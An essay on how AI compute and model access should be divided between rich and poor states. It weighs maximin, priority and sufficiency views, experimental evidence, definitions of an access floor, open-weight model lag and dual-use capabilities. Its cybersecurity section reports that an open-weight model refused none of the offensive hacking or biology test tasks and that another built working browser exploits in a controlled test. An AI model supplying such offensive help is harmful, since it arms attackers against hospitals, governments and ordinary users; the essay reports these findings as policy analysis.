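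Maximin gives R no compute, because P is the worst-off state however the compute is split. Even with the entire stock, P reaches only 150, half of R's starting level. The hundredth unit raises P by about 0.5, whereas it would have raised R by 20 as R's first unit.

To meet the floor, P has to gain 60, going from 50 to 110. That takes 36 units and leaves 64 for R. The total gain falls from 223.6 to 220, a loss of about 1.6%. The loss is small because near the best split the last few units do almost as much good in one state as in the other. Higher floors would reduce the total gain more, by 4.8% at 120, 10.6% at 130, 20.8% at 140, and 55% at 150. There isn't enough compute to meet a floor above 150.

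Equal division and double weight give the same answer by coincidence. P converts compute half as well as R, and doubling the weight on P's gains exactly offsets this. A weight of 1.5 would give P 36 of the 100 units, as the floor does. A weight of 3 would give it 69, and a weight of 10 would give it 96, close to maximin. A fixed weight is a simplification, since P's claim should weaken as P gets better off. If the moral value of welfare grew with its logarithm, P would get about 70 units.

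A weight and a floor can produce the same split, but a weight shifts every division towards the state it favours, while a floor only protects a state from being left far behind. If the stock of compute grew to 180 units, maximising the total would by itself give P 36 units, so the floor would have no effect. A weight of 1.5 would still direct 36% of the compute to P, or nearly 65 units.

Improving P's conversion would change the result even more. If better power lines and training doubled its multiplier to 20, P would need only nine units to reach 110, and maximising the total would give it 50.

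### Equality, priority and levelling down

Most egalitarians care about welfare, and equal shares of compute leave R and P with very unequal welfare. No division of the compute could close the gap. That would require making R worse off, for instance by shutting down its own data centres until its welfare fell to 150.

The view that inequality is bad in itself faces what Derek Parfit called the Levelling Down Objection. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, illustrates it with two outcomes. In one, everyone has a welfare of 9. In the other, half the people have 99 and half have 100. Anyone who holds this view must say that the first outcome is better in at least one respect, although it is far worse for everyone.

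Egalitarians can reply that other values matter too, so they would never choose the first outcome. Parfit (2012) thought this missed the point, because a theory can be wrong about what counts in favour of an outcome even if its overall verdict is right. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism defended*, instead disputes the objection's premise that nothing can improve an outcome unless it benefits someone. The dispute is unresolved, but it matters less for AI than it may seem, because if R used its lead to dominate P, slowing R down would make P safer. That is an ordinary benefit to P, so the objection doesn't apply in that case.

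Parfit's alternative is the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. He compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Levelling down has no appeal on this view because it benefits nobody.

It is hard to decide how much priority to give the worst off. Maximin gives them absolute priority, and Crisp illustrates the consequence with an example. One person is in serious pain, at a welfare level of 8.9, and a thousand others are in nearly as much pain, at 9.1. If we can either give the first person a chocolate or raise the thousand to 100, maximin requires us to give the chocolate.

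Finite weights avoid that result, but they can let small benefits to many well-off people outweigh large benefits to a few badly off people. In another of Crisp's cases, ten people live at level 1 and 15,000 live at 98. The first unit of improvement above level 1 has a moral weight of 100, the next 99, and so on. Raising the ten by 50 units each is worth 37,750. Giving each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, worth one unit at a weight of 3, is worth 45,000, so the chocolates take priority. Different finite weights would change only the number of well-off people needed for this result. A company with hundreds of millions of comfortable users could use the same reasoning to justify making its chatbot slightly faster rather than serving a few hundred clinics.

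### The case for enough

Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that both approaches miss people's real concern. He thought we object to poverty because poor people have too little, not because others have more. If everyone had enough, he wrote, it would be "of no moral consequence" that some people were richer. In his view, people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be.

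Crisp argues for the sufficiency view with a case set in Beverly Hills. We can give fine wine either to ten rich people at welfare level 80 or to 10,000 super-rich people at level 90. It seems absurd to give the rich priority because they are worse off, even if the two groups were the same size and benefited equally. Crisp concludes that above some level of welfare, people who are worse off no longer get priority. He explains this by imagining an impartial observer who feels compassion for people who are badly off and wishes everyone else well without favouring any of them.

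He therefore proposes that below the threshold, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipients are, the more of them there are and the larger it is. Above the threshold, only the total matters. Benefits below the threshold, unless trivial, take absolute priority over benefits above it, so the chocolates cannot outweigh them. On this view, a dispute between Norway and Switzerland over who gets a new model first would raise no question of distributive justice.

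Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) is the best-known reply. *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly 2007) explains that Casal distinguishes between a positive thesis, that it matters that people live above some threshold, and a negative thesis, that certain further distributive requirements are irrelevant. She accepts that sufficiency principles can supplement principles of equality and priority but denies that they can replace them.

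*Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer 2021) quotes her hospital example, which is a good test of the negative thesis. Every patient already has enough medicine, food and comfort. The hospital then receives a huge donation of luxuries, and its administrators arbitrarily give all of them to a few patients. That is unfair, even though nobody lacks anything important. The Beverly Hills and hospital examples support opposite conclusions, and the hospital seems closer to AI, where somebody is handing out a new good and can be asked to justify the shares.

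Justifying a guaranteed floor requires only the positive thesis. One can insist that P reach 110 and still care how R and P divide the rest. Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, defends a version of this position, on which our reasons for benefiting people change but don't disappear once they have enough.

### Why draw the line there?

If the floor is 110, a state at 109 has a powerful claim, while one at 111 may have none. Casal finds it strange that people could "suddenly plummet from having absolute priority to no priority whatsoever". Richard Arneson, another critic, adds that a small change in someone's condition shouldn't make a large difference to what others must do. Welfare comes in degrees, so any particular line looks arbitrary.

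*Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a weak version of the sufficiency view that avoids this sudden drop in priority. The extra weight on a person's gains shrinks continuously to zero as the person approaches the threshold. A state at 109 would then have only slightly more priority than a state at 111. But this is in effect a priority view with an upper limit, and according to the paper, Frankfurt and Crisp would be unhappy with it.

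Timmer defends thresholds more directly. He argues that day and night differ even though nobody can name the moment when one becomes the other. He also thinks people can choose a threshold through a fair procedure and leave it open to challenge, as countries do with a voting age, rather than having to discover it as a fact. Timmer correctly adds that Rawls faced the same problem, because he gave basic liberties absolute priority over economic opportunities, but this doesn't solve the problem.

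A threshold may be easier to set for access to AI than for welfare, because access partly comes in steps. A large model needs a certain amount of memory to run at a useful speed, and a clinic with half that amount gets less than half the benefit. These steps narrow down where a sensible floor could go, though the choice also depends on what the floor is for.

### When not everyone can reach the floor

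Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when only forty units exist. If the medicine were shared equally, everyone would get four units and die. It is better to save eight people, although that leaves two with nothing. The case suggests that a scarce resource should be divided so that as many people as possible get enough.

That rule is far less attractive when falling short is not fatal. Suppose two poor states stand at 50 and 80, the floor is 110, and we have nine units of compute to divide. A state gains 10√x from x units, so all nine would raise either state by 30. If we wanted as many states as possible to reach the floor, we would give all nine to the state at 80, which would reach 110, and leave the poorer one at 50. If we wanted the smallest total shortfall, we would give each state 4.5 units, and they would end at about 71 and 101. Under maximin,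 we would give all nine to the poorer state, and both would stand at 80.

Knight objects to the standard sufficiency view partly because it implies that small gains that lift someone over the line can outweigh much larger gains for people far below it. On Benbaji's interpretation in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, being the worse off of two people below the line doesn't by itself give someone priority. That seems hard to accept in the case of the two states, where the cost and the gain are identical and one state is much poorer. Crisp's weighting below the threshold handles this case better. Counting how many people reach the line makes sense only where usefulness jumps at that point, as with Frankfurt's medicine.

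A shortage can also be permanent. Widerquist, in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, points out that rare diseases and accidents will always push some people below any threshold. If their needs have absolute priority, society must spend all its discretionary money on harder and harder cases, and nobody can live above the minimum. Likewise, in the example of R and P, a floor of 160 would give P all 100 units and still leave it short, while R would get nothing.

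Knight's remedy is to balance sufficiency against other goals rather than give it absolute priority. A floor could have a very heavy weight, or a budget that caps what others must pay. Another solution for AI is to guarantee access rather than welfare. Even unlimited compute may not bring a country at war up to a decent standard of living, but providers can still supply a stated amount of access at a finite cost.

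### What people choose when they don't know their place

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. He thought they would choose maximin, which he called the difference principle when applied to a society's institutions. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier argued that they would maximise average utility. If they had an equal chance of living in R or P, Harsanyi's reasoning would lead to the 80–20 split, while Rawls's would give P everything.

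*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested this by asking people. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes the whole research programme. Frohlich and Oppenheimer think Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed because each was guessing, alone, what a varied group would decide after discussion.

The experimenters put students into groups of five and taught them four principles for distributing income: maximise the average, maximise the lowest income, maximise the average with a guaranteed floor, and maximise the average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom. A group that wanted a floor or a limit had to name the amount. The members discussed the principles and had to choose one unanimously. Each member then drew an income class at random and received real money according to the group's principle. If a group could not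 agree, the experimenters picked the distribution at random.

About 78% of the groups chose to maximise the average with a floor. Around 12% chose to maximise the average alone, 9% the limit on the gap, and about 1% maximin. In later sessions, participants earned income by correcting spelling mistakes, and the experimenters taxed and topped up their pay under the principle in force. Participants still supported a floor after paying for it.

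The first experiments took place in Canada and the United States. Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa repeated them in Poland, where groups again favoured a floor, and other researchers ran versions in South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, by Teng, Wang and Yang, reviews this literature along with experiments in which people chose alone or by majority vote, and finds little support for maximin in any of it. In two of the experiments in which people chose alone, only 13.7% and 9% of the subjects behaved as maximin requires.

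Teng and colleagues suspected that the stakes were too low, since the poorest participant lost only a few dollars. In their own experiment in Taiwan, subjects chose between splits for two players, not knowing which player they would be. The split with the highest total gave one player 240 and the other nothing, and the most equal sensible split gave each 80. Both players could then earn more money by moving sliders on a computer to exact positions. In one version, only players who had received at least 75 could see the numbers that made this task easy. A clear majority in that version chose 80 each, though it cut the total by a third.

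The researchers count this as support for Rawls, but it supports a floor just as well, because only the 80–80 split got both players above the threshold of 75. Another version of the experiment better separates maximin from a floor. It had a threshold of 35, which the 160–40 split also meets, and a smaller loss for falling short. A little over a third of the subjects still chose the equal split. So some people seem to want maximin for its own sake, though most want to be sure of having what they need.

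Basing a rule for states on these choices is risky. The students might have ended up poor themselves, but a delegate from a rich country knows that the country will still be rich after the vote. The students also lived with the result, while a government would be choosing for villagers whom the access may never reach.

Another difference is that the experimenters supplied the money in the laboratory, while companies own frontier models and much of the compute. Frohlich and Oppenheimer take this worry seriously and trace it to Nozick's defence of ownership. Their groups also chose rules for a single society in which someone could collect the taxes, and no one can do that between states. Rawls imagined a separate veil of ignorance for the representatives of peoples, and didn't think they would choose a global maximin.

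The experiments are therefore good evidence that ordinary people in several countries find a floor reasonable when they might need it, and that few of them will give up as much as maximin requires, but they are weak evidence about which agreements governments would sign.

### Dividing what lies above the floor

Once P has its 36 units, somebody has to decide who gets the other 64. The table gives them all to R because that maximises the total, but other divisions are possible.

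The simplest rule is to sell access. Prices direct compute to buyers who value it highly, and the revenue helps pay for the next generation of models. But what buyers can bid depends on their wealth, so a bank in the rich state can outbid a hospital in the poor state even when the hospital would do more good with the compute. Selling would therefore match the rule of maximising total benefit only if a dollar were worth as much to people in both states. With a floor, the hospital would still have some access, which makes the case for leaving the rest to the market much stronger.

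Access above the floor could depend partly on what a country contributed to developing an AI system, because nobody's basic claim depends on this extra access. Contribution is a poor basis for the floor itself. A developer could reserve extra access for countries whose workers labelled its training data or whose speakers supplied recordings of a rare language.

People who hold the priority view would still favour the needier state above the floor, and would have to decide how much total benefit to give up for it, as with the weights in the example. They have a further reason to worry about a fixed floor, because some uses of AI are competitive. Timmer discusses a parallel in schooling, where an education is good to have but its value in getting a job depends on how much education everyone else has. Similarly, a bank's defensive software may be worth less each year if attackers get better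 models, even if the bank's own access never changes. Inequality can also do other damage. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* (Deveaux, 2017) cites warnings from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that inequality threatens growth, stability and social mobility.

One response is to let the floor vary. Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, proposes two thresholds, one fixed and one that depends on relative fairness. Another response is to add a ceiling. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that people who believe in a floor have reasons to accept a ceiling too. But a ceiling on compute could keep R from doing research that would later help everyone, so a variable floor looks better for AI.

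In practice, states may bargain. In a standard model by the mathematician John Nash, the two sides choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal. If R and P would both get nothing without a deal, they split the 100 units equally. If R owns all 100 and can use them alone, every unit it hands over is a loss, and P gets nothing unless it can offer something in return, such as copper, customers or votes at the United Nations. If P already had a floor, it could turn down a deal that demanded its health records or its vote, and its clinics would still have the 36 units.

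## What a floor of AI access should contain

In the example of the rich state R and the poor state P, the floor was 36 units of compute, with no definition of a unit. A real agreement would have to define what the floor guarantees. It could give each person a fixed quantity of use, list tasks that people must be able to do with AI, limit how far a state's best available model may lag behind the frontier, or reserve a share of the world's compute. These four kinds of floor might cost about the same in the first year, but after a year of fast progress they would give recipients very different things. Some would be worth little in a country with daily power cuts.

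### Four definitions, two tests

A fixed quantity per person is the easiest floor to specify and price. Suppose everyone gets 100,000 tokens of input (questions and documents) and 20,000 tokens of output (answers) a month, enough for a few dozen short exchanges. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for that model, which is close to the frontier. At those prices the allowance costs 40 cents per person per month, or about $96 million a year for a country of 20 million people. Claude Opus 5.5 would cost twice as much.

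People with this allowance fall behind everyone else in a year of rapid progress. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. On that index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step before answering. Models without that kind of reasoning gained 6 points a year. Using the new abilities also takes more tokens, and an hour of software repair can use up many people's monthly allowances. If the agreement doesn't name a model, the provider can meet it with its oldest and cheapest one.

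An allowance of chips has the same weakness. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If a state received the same number of chips, of the same speed, every quarter, its share of new capacity would fall by 60% in twelve months.

A provider can deliver a guaranteed number of tokens even where unreliable electricity keeps people from using them all. A clinic with power for half the day might use only half its tokens. If unused tokens rolled over, the clinic could catch up on paperwork later, but it still couldn't use the AI for a patient who arrives during an outage.

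A list of tasks avoids that problem. It might require that a nurse can check a dose in her own language, that a pupil can get a wrong answer explained, and that a ministry can find the known flaws in its software. If a power cut stops the nurse from checking the dose, the floor is unmet until somebody supplies a battery or a small model that runs offline on her phone. Progress also makes the listed tasks cheaper, as the collapse in the price of 2022-quality AI showed. But the list goes out of date, so someone has to keep adding to it. A larger problem is that no AI company could sensibly promise to meet such a list, because the nurse also needs electricity from a grid that the company doesn't run.

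A maximum lag, such as a right to use models no more than six months behind the frontier, needs no revision because the recipient's model improves whenever the frontier does. But six months is a bigger gap when progress is faster. It amounts to 7 points on Epoch's index at the recent pace, compared with 3 at the slower one. The agreement would also have to define the frontier. If the frontier meant the best model on sale, a developer could keep its newest system for itself and still comply. This floor fails the electricity test completely, because a state could have the right to use a recent model but lack the electricity to run a computer.

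The remaining option is to define the floor as a share of world compute, so that it grows as the total grows. Current shares are very uneven. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the United States at about 75% of the world's AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%, which leaves 5% for everyone else, nearly three quarters of humanity. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026) similarly reports that two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading systems.

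A guaranteed share would protect poor states from being left behind, but it ties their entitlement to how much compute other countries use. If Americans used twice as much compute to make video clips, Malawi's entitlement would rise even if Malawians' needs hadn't changed. Chips installed in a country with daily power outages would also sit idle much of the time. Data centres abroad could host the share and keep the chips running, but people without reliable electricity would still struggle to charge the phones they need to use it.

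| Floor | After a year of rapid progress | With unreliable electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantity per person | Falls behind what others have | Provider complies, but people lose what they can't use |
| List of tasks | Cheaper to meet, but the list needs updating | Unmet until someone supplies power or an offline tool |
| Maximum lag | Keeps up, though each month of lag is a bigger gap | Provider complies, whatever people can actually use |
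| Share of world compute | Grows with the total, whatever the need | Provider complies, but chips at home stand idle |

The list of tasks comes closest to the purpose of a floor. A workable agreement would probably start from the tasks, specify how much compute and how recent a model they require, and make the providers responsible for supplying both. Governments and donors would be responsible for the electricity and the training. Both parts would need revising every year or so, and the requirements would have to differ between countries because the same model does more good in some places than in others.

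### Conversion

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen explained why in *Equality of What?*, a 1979 lecture. Rawls had proposed to judge people's shares by their "primary goods", such as income and opportunities. Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A disabled man may need far more money than his neighbour to get around town, so equal incomes leave him with less freedom of movement. Measuring satisfaction instead doesn't solve the problem, because he may be cheerful by temperament and ask for nothing. Sen proposed judging shares by capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and to be. How much mobility a bicycle provides, for example, depends on whether its owner can ride it and whether there are roads.

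In these terms, the first, third and fourth floors guarantee a good, while the list of tasks guarantees a capability. Conversion connects the two.

The losses at each step between access and benefit multiply. A clinic might have power for 60% of its opening hours and a working connection for 80% of those. If the model's answers in the local language are usable 70% of the time, and the nurse acts correctly on 75% of the usable ones, the clinic gets about a quarter of the benefit the model could provide (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 ≈ 0.25). Having power for 90% of opening hours would increase the benefit by half without changing the model.

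The same effect appears in the two-state example, where P gained 10√x from x units of compute and needed a gain of 60 to reach the floor. If better wiring and training raise its gain to 12√x, P needs only 25 units, because 12 × √25 = 60. A 20% improvement in conversion therefore cuts the compute required by almost a third. The 11 units saved would lift R from 460 to about 473. The floor also no longer reduces the total benefit, since maximising the total would give P 26.5 units, slightly more than it needs. R therefore has a selfish reason to help pay for P's power lines, provided that they cost less than the compute they save.

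The formula also gives P more compute if P becomes less able to benefit from it. If P's gain fell to 8√x, it would need about 56 units, and at 6√x it would need all 100. A government that let its grid decay would become entitled to more compute. Donors could reasonably base the amount on conditions that a government can't quickly change, such as poverty and terrain, and refuse to compensate for neglect. But most of the people who suffer from the neglect aren't responsible for it, so some of the extra compute should probably still go to them, perhaps directly through clinics and schools.

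Language also affects conversion. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN summary of work by the organisation's scientific panel on AI, reports that models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get round safety protections more easily in some of them. Zenobia Chan describes another obstacle in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026). A public agency that builds its routines around one provider may find switching too disruptive, even if that provider raises its prices.

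Sadki (2026), in *You cannot download a data centre*, advises health ministries to measure the cost per successful task. Suppose one model costs one cent per attempt but gives a usable answer in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, only a quarter of the time, while another costs three cents and succeeds nine times in ten. The first costs four cents per usable answer and the second about 3.3. An allowance counted in tokens would make the first model look more generous, even though it is the worse one. The calculation also understates the first model's disadvantage, because it leaves out the harm done by wrong answers.

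### What trials in poor countries have found

Some of the best evidence comes from a randomised school trial in Sierra Leone, which Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). Teachers led pupils in using the company's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a typical year's progress and enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The strongest students gained most.

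Google made the product and published the result, so an independent replication would be valuable, and eight weeks is too short to tell whether the gains last. Still, the effect is impressive for a cheap intervention in a very poor country. The distribution of the gains is more troubling, because a floor is meant for those who have least, and the pupils furthest behind gained the least from equal access. The trial also tested software used by teachers who had organised lessons around it, and a free account alone might have done much less.

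An experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya found a starker version of the same pattern. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of them a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the others an ordinary business guide. On average the adviser made no difference. Entrepreneurs who were doing well beforehand improved their results by about 15%, while those who were doing badly did about 8% worse. Both groups asked for advice, but the weaker entrepreneurs tended to ask about harder problems. So equal access can leave some recipients worse off than no access, even when a floor measured in tokens has been met.

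Results were better in a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost 40,000 patient visits there. During some of the visits, a model ran in the background and warned the clinician of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. Patients whose clinicians had it were not significantly more likely to report feeling better. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the study. The clinics already had electronic records and managers who coached staff in using the warnings, so the study is weak evidence of how the tool would perform in a rural health post with neither.

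These trials support a floor of particular services, with someone local to run them, more than they support handing out accounts. UNIN likewise notes documented benefits in health and agriculture from applications designed for specific tasks. The Kenyan studies also used models that were soon far behind the frontier, so people in poor countries may not need the newest system for teaching arithmetic or catching a wrong prescription.

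### Open-weight models as an unplanned floor

Open-weight models already give poor states part of what a guaranteed floor would, though nobody designed them for that purpose. They lag behind frontier models, and several groups now measure the gap.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model available on 3 December 2026 and looks back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. The open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A government that can't or won't use Chinese models therefore has a floor about three months further behind than one that uses them. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gaps are longer.

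His figures show why a treaty based on lag would be awkward. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The gap then grew daily because no better open model appeared. A guarantee that the lag would not exceed ninety days would have been met through November and broken on 1 December, although nobody had withdrawn anything.

The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open ones roughly four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which may explain some of the difference. The lag in months also doesn't always match the gap in ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a May 2026 finding that open models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index. At the usual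 pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months.

In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Earlier that year, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months for older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap is widening again.

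A state that gets a model's weights for free must still pay to run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, about as much as ninety ordinary laptops have combined. A server that can hold them needs eight or more of the largest AI chips and draws more than ten kilowatts at full load. A ministry with daily power outages would also need generators. Sadki thinks most developing countries can still hope to control their models, but not the hardware they run on.

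States without the hardware can rent it abroad or use smaller models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year. So the unplanned floor has two levels. A country with money for foreign servers and a good internet connection can be about three months behind, while a clinic that relies on a single computer may be closer to a year behind.

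For many purposes a year is fine, and the UN's scientific panel takes a similar view. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel's November 2026 brief described three routes: using existing systems, running or adapting open models, and building one's own. The panel said that the effect of frontier models on the productivity of whole economies remains uncertain, and that countries can adapt a language model at modest cost with rented compute and well-chosen local data. It argued that data has the highest reuse value of anything a country can invest in but currently attracts the least investment. For instance, a collection of medical conversations in Khmer can improve every later model that a Cambodian hospital uses.

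The panel's advice is sound for schools, farms and most clinics. It also suggests that a floor for these uses could be cheap, since the money would go mainly on data, hosting and people rather than licences for the newest models. Such a floor would still depend on companies continuing to publish weights, and it would be enough only if what matters is how good a state's own AI is, regardless of what other states have.

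### When rivals have better systems

That assumption holds for a maize blight, which doesn't become harder to fight when a better model comes out. It fails when an opponent is using AI too. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift pointed out in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006) that with positional goods, whose value depends on how much of them other people have, falling behind makes a person worse off in absolute terms. Even someone who holds the sufficiency view has a reason to care about the gap in such cases.

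The clearest case is the bank whose defences weaken as attackers get better models. If open-weight models keep trailing the best closed ones by six to seven months, criminals will by next summer be able to download a model as good at finding flaws as today's best closed model, and better ones after that.

Criminals don't need much money to exploit this. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied fixes to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they repaired, and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users. Those who update late, probably including many with old phones and expensive mobile data, are exposed for longer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

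Relative position also matters in commerce and diplomacy, though less. A garment exporter can lose orders to a competitor with better software and still be more productive than it was the year before. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that states without their own frontier models, or the hardware to train them, must choose between dependency and weakness. That seems too stark. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that countries will combine assured access to foreign models with cheaper capacity at home in case that access fails, which would leave them dependent but not helpless.

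A small state doesn't need parity with the world's best-equipped intelligence agency, and has never had it in conventional weapons either. Most of its banks and hospitals face criminals who use whatever is freely available, so the floor doesn't have to become a guarantee of equality, as the argument from relative position would imply if any exploitable gap were unacceptable. These institutions need to find their own flaws before the criminals do, which means their defensive tools have to arrive before equally good open-weight models. At the moment, that requires a lag of clearly less than six months behind the closed frontier, to leave time for repairs. A fixed standard is enough for tutoring and crop advice, so a sensible floor would set a maximum lag for defence and a list of tasks for almost everything else.

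### Leaving out dual-use capabilities

Someone could use the model a bank needs for defence to rob other banks, because finding a flaw in your own software takes the same skill as finding one in somebody else's. In biology, knowledge of how a virus spreads likewise helps both vaccine designers and anyone who wants to start an epidemic.

Providers have good reasons to leave such capabilities out. A floor covers every state, including some that run their own hacking operations and others that can't police the people who do. If the floor consists of downloadable weights, the provider can't correct a mistake later. A safety evaluation reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks the evaluators set. Most recipients would lose nothing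 if these capabilities were left out, because uses such as tutoring don't require them.

Developers can do this selectively, at least in part. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. People who download a model can retrain it, so a determined group might restore some of that ability, but the reduction still makes writing exploits harder for everyone else.

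A poor state can argue that excluding it from frontier AI hurts defenders more than attackers. According to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) reflects their belief that nobody can any longer confine AI's offensive abilities to benign users, and Uren agrees. If criminals can download a capable model anyway, a rule that keeps it from a hospital's security team mostly hurts the hospital.

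That argument depends on how capable the open models are. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. So withholding the newest systems does keep some hacking ability from attackers for a few months. Defenders can use those months to find and fix flaws before a free model can find the same ones, but only if they have access to the closed model. A state without that access can't begin its own search until the delay is over.

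Rich countries' repairs help everyone who runs the same software. When engineers in California fix a browser, users in Malawi benefit too if they install the fix promptly. But nobody in California is checking Malawi's tax portal or birth register, and these are the systems whose loss would harm a poor state most.

The balance is different in biology. An engineered epidemic could kill people in every country, including those the floor is meant to help. Excluded states would also give up little that they need, because a health ministry can watch for outbreaks and distribute vaccines without being able to design a pathogen. It is therefore fairly easy to justify leaving the most dangerous biological capabilities out of the floor, as long as the same rule applies to ordinary customers in rich countries.

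For cybersecurity, one option between full access and none is to give the strongest models only to vetted defenders. When Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios. By mid-October, Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 among models with downloadable weights, so the partners' head start can't have lasted much more than two months.

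Such programmes favour organisations that the company already knows. A three-person security team at a finance ministry has no track record and may not hear of the programme until it is over. A floor could correct this by reserving places for every state's national response team, or for a regional team where a country has none. Vetting would also have to continue after admission, because officials change jobs and governments fall. This raises the question of how closely a provider may monitor its users.

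The other option is to supply the protection without giving states access to the model. The provider, or an international body working with it, would scan a state's public systems, report the flaws and help repair them. This suits countries with poor conversion especially well, since they wouldn't need specialists who can run the model. It would also give no one new offensive ability.

But whoever scans a government's systems learns how to break into them. A state that accepted this service from an American or Chinese company might protect itself from criminals but expose itself to a great power. It would be safer if the state could choose between several providers, or if its own staff ran the scan on a machine inside the country and sent nothing out. Running the scan locally would require a copy of the model's weights in the country, on secure hardware that the provider would have to trust,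 and few developers of closed models are likely to agree to that soon. Until they do, many poor states will probably have to choose which outsider learns their weaknesses.

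## What makes a floor guaranteed

A clinic in Malawi that uses a free chatbot has access to AI but no guaranteed floor, because the company can stop serving it at any time. With a floor, the clinic would keep its access even if serving it became expensive or politically awkward.

The American philosopher Henry Shue described the difference in *Basic Rights* (1980). He argued that someone with a right to a thing can demand that other people secure it for her against "standard threats", meaning serious dangers that are common and that people can do something about. For AI access, the standard threats are that the price rises, the developer fails or loses interest, or a government orders the developer to stop providing access.

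A guarantee against these threats has four parts:

- Somebody in particular has the duty to provide the access. If the duty falls on "the international community", nobody has failed when the access doesn't arrive.
- The entitlement is definite enough for both sides to tell whether the provider has met it.
- Neither the provider nor its government can withdraw the access at will.
- If access fails anyway, the recipient has a remedy, such as a replacement service, compensation, or a hearing before someone who can order either.

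An ordinary API contract typically lets the provider end the service at short notice and offers the customer little more than a refund. A contract with a company also cannot stop that company's government from intervening, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to a small group of vetted organisations. They could use it to defend software against attack, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

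At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it now needed a licence before giving either model to any user abroad or any foreign national anywhere, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models kept running.

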